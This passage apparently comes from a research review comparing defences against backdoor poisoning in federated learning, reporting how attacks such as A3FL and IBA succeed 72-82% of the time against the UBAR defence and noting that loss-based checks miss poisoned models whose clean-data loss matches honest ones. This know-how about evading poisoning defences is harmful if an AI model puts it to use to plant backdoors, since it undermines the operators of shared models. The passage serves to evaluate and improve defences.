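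Neither benchmark tests a defence in which clients vote on a global model. Dao and colleagues cite CrowdGuard but did not include it among the 17 defences they implemented. Bouchiha and colleagues studied networks that have no global model to vote on. The closest defence in either benchmark is UBAR, in which each client filters its neighbours' models partly by their loss on its own data.

UBAR kept Neurotoxin's success on CIFAR-10 to 12.8% with IID data and 22.6% with non-IID data, but A3FL and IBA succeeded between 72% and 82% of the time. In a separate test of A3FL on traffic signs, Bouchiha and colleagues found that the loss check helped little because poisoned and honest models had similar losses on clean data. This suggests that BaFFLe may also miss such attacks, since its error rates change only when predicted labels change, while loss can also reflect changes in confidence. But BaFFLe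 might do better than UBAR, whose clients each decide alone and don't compare per-class errors with those of earlier models.
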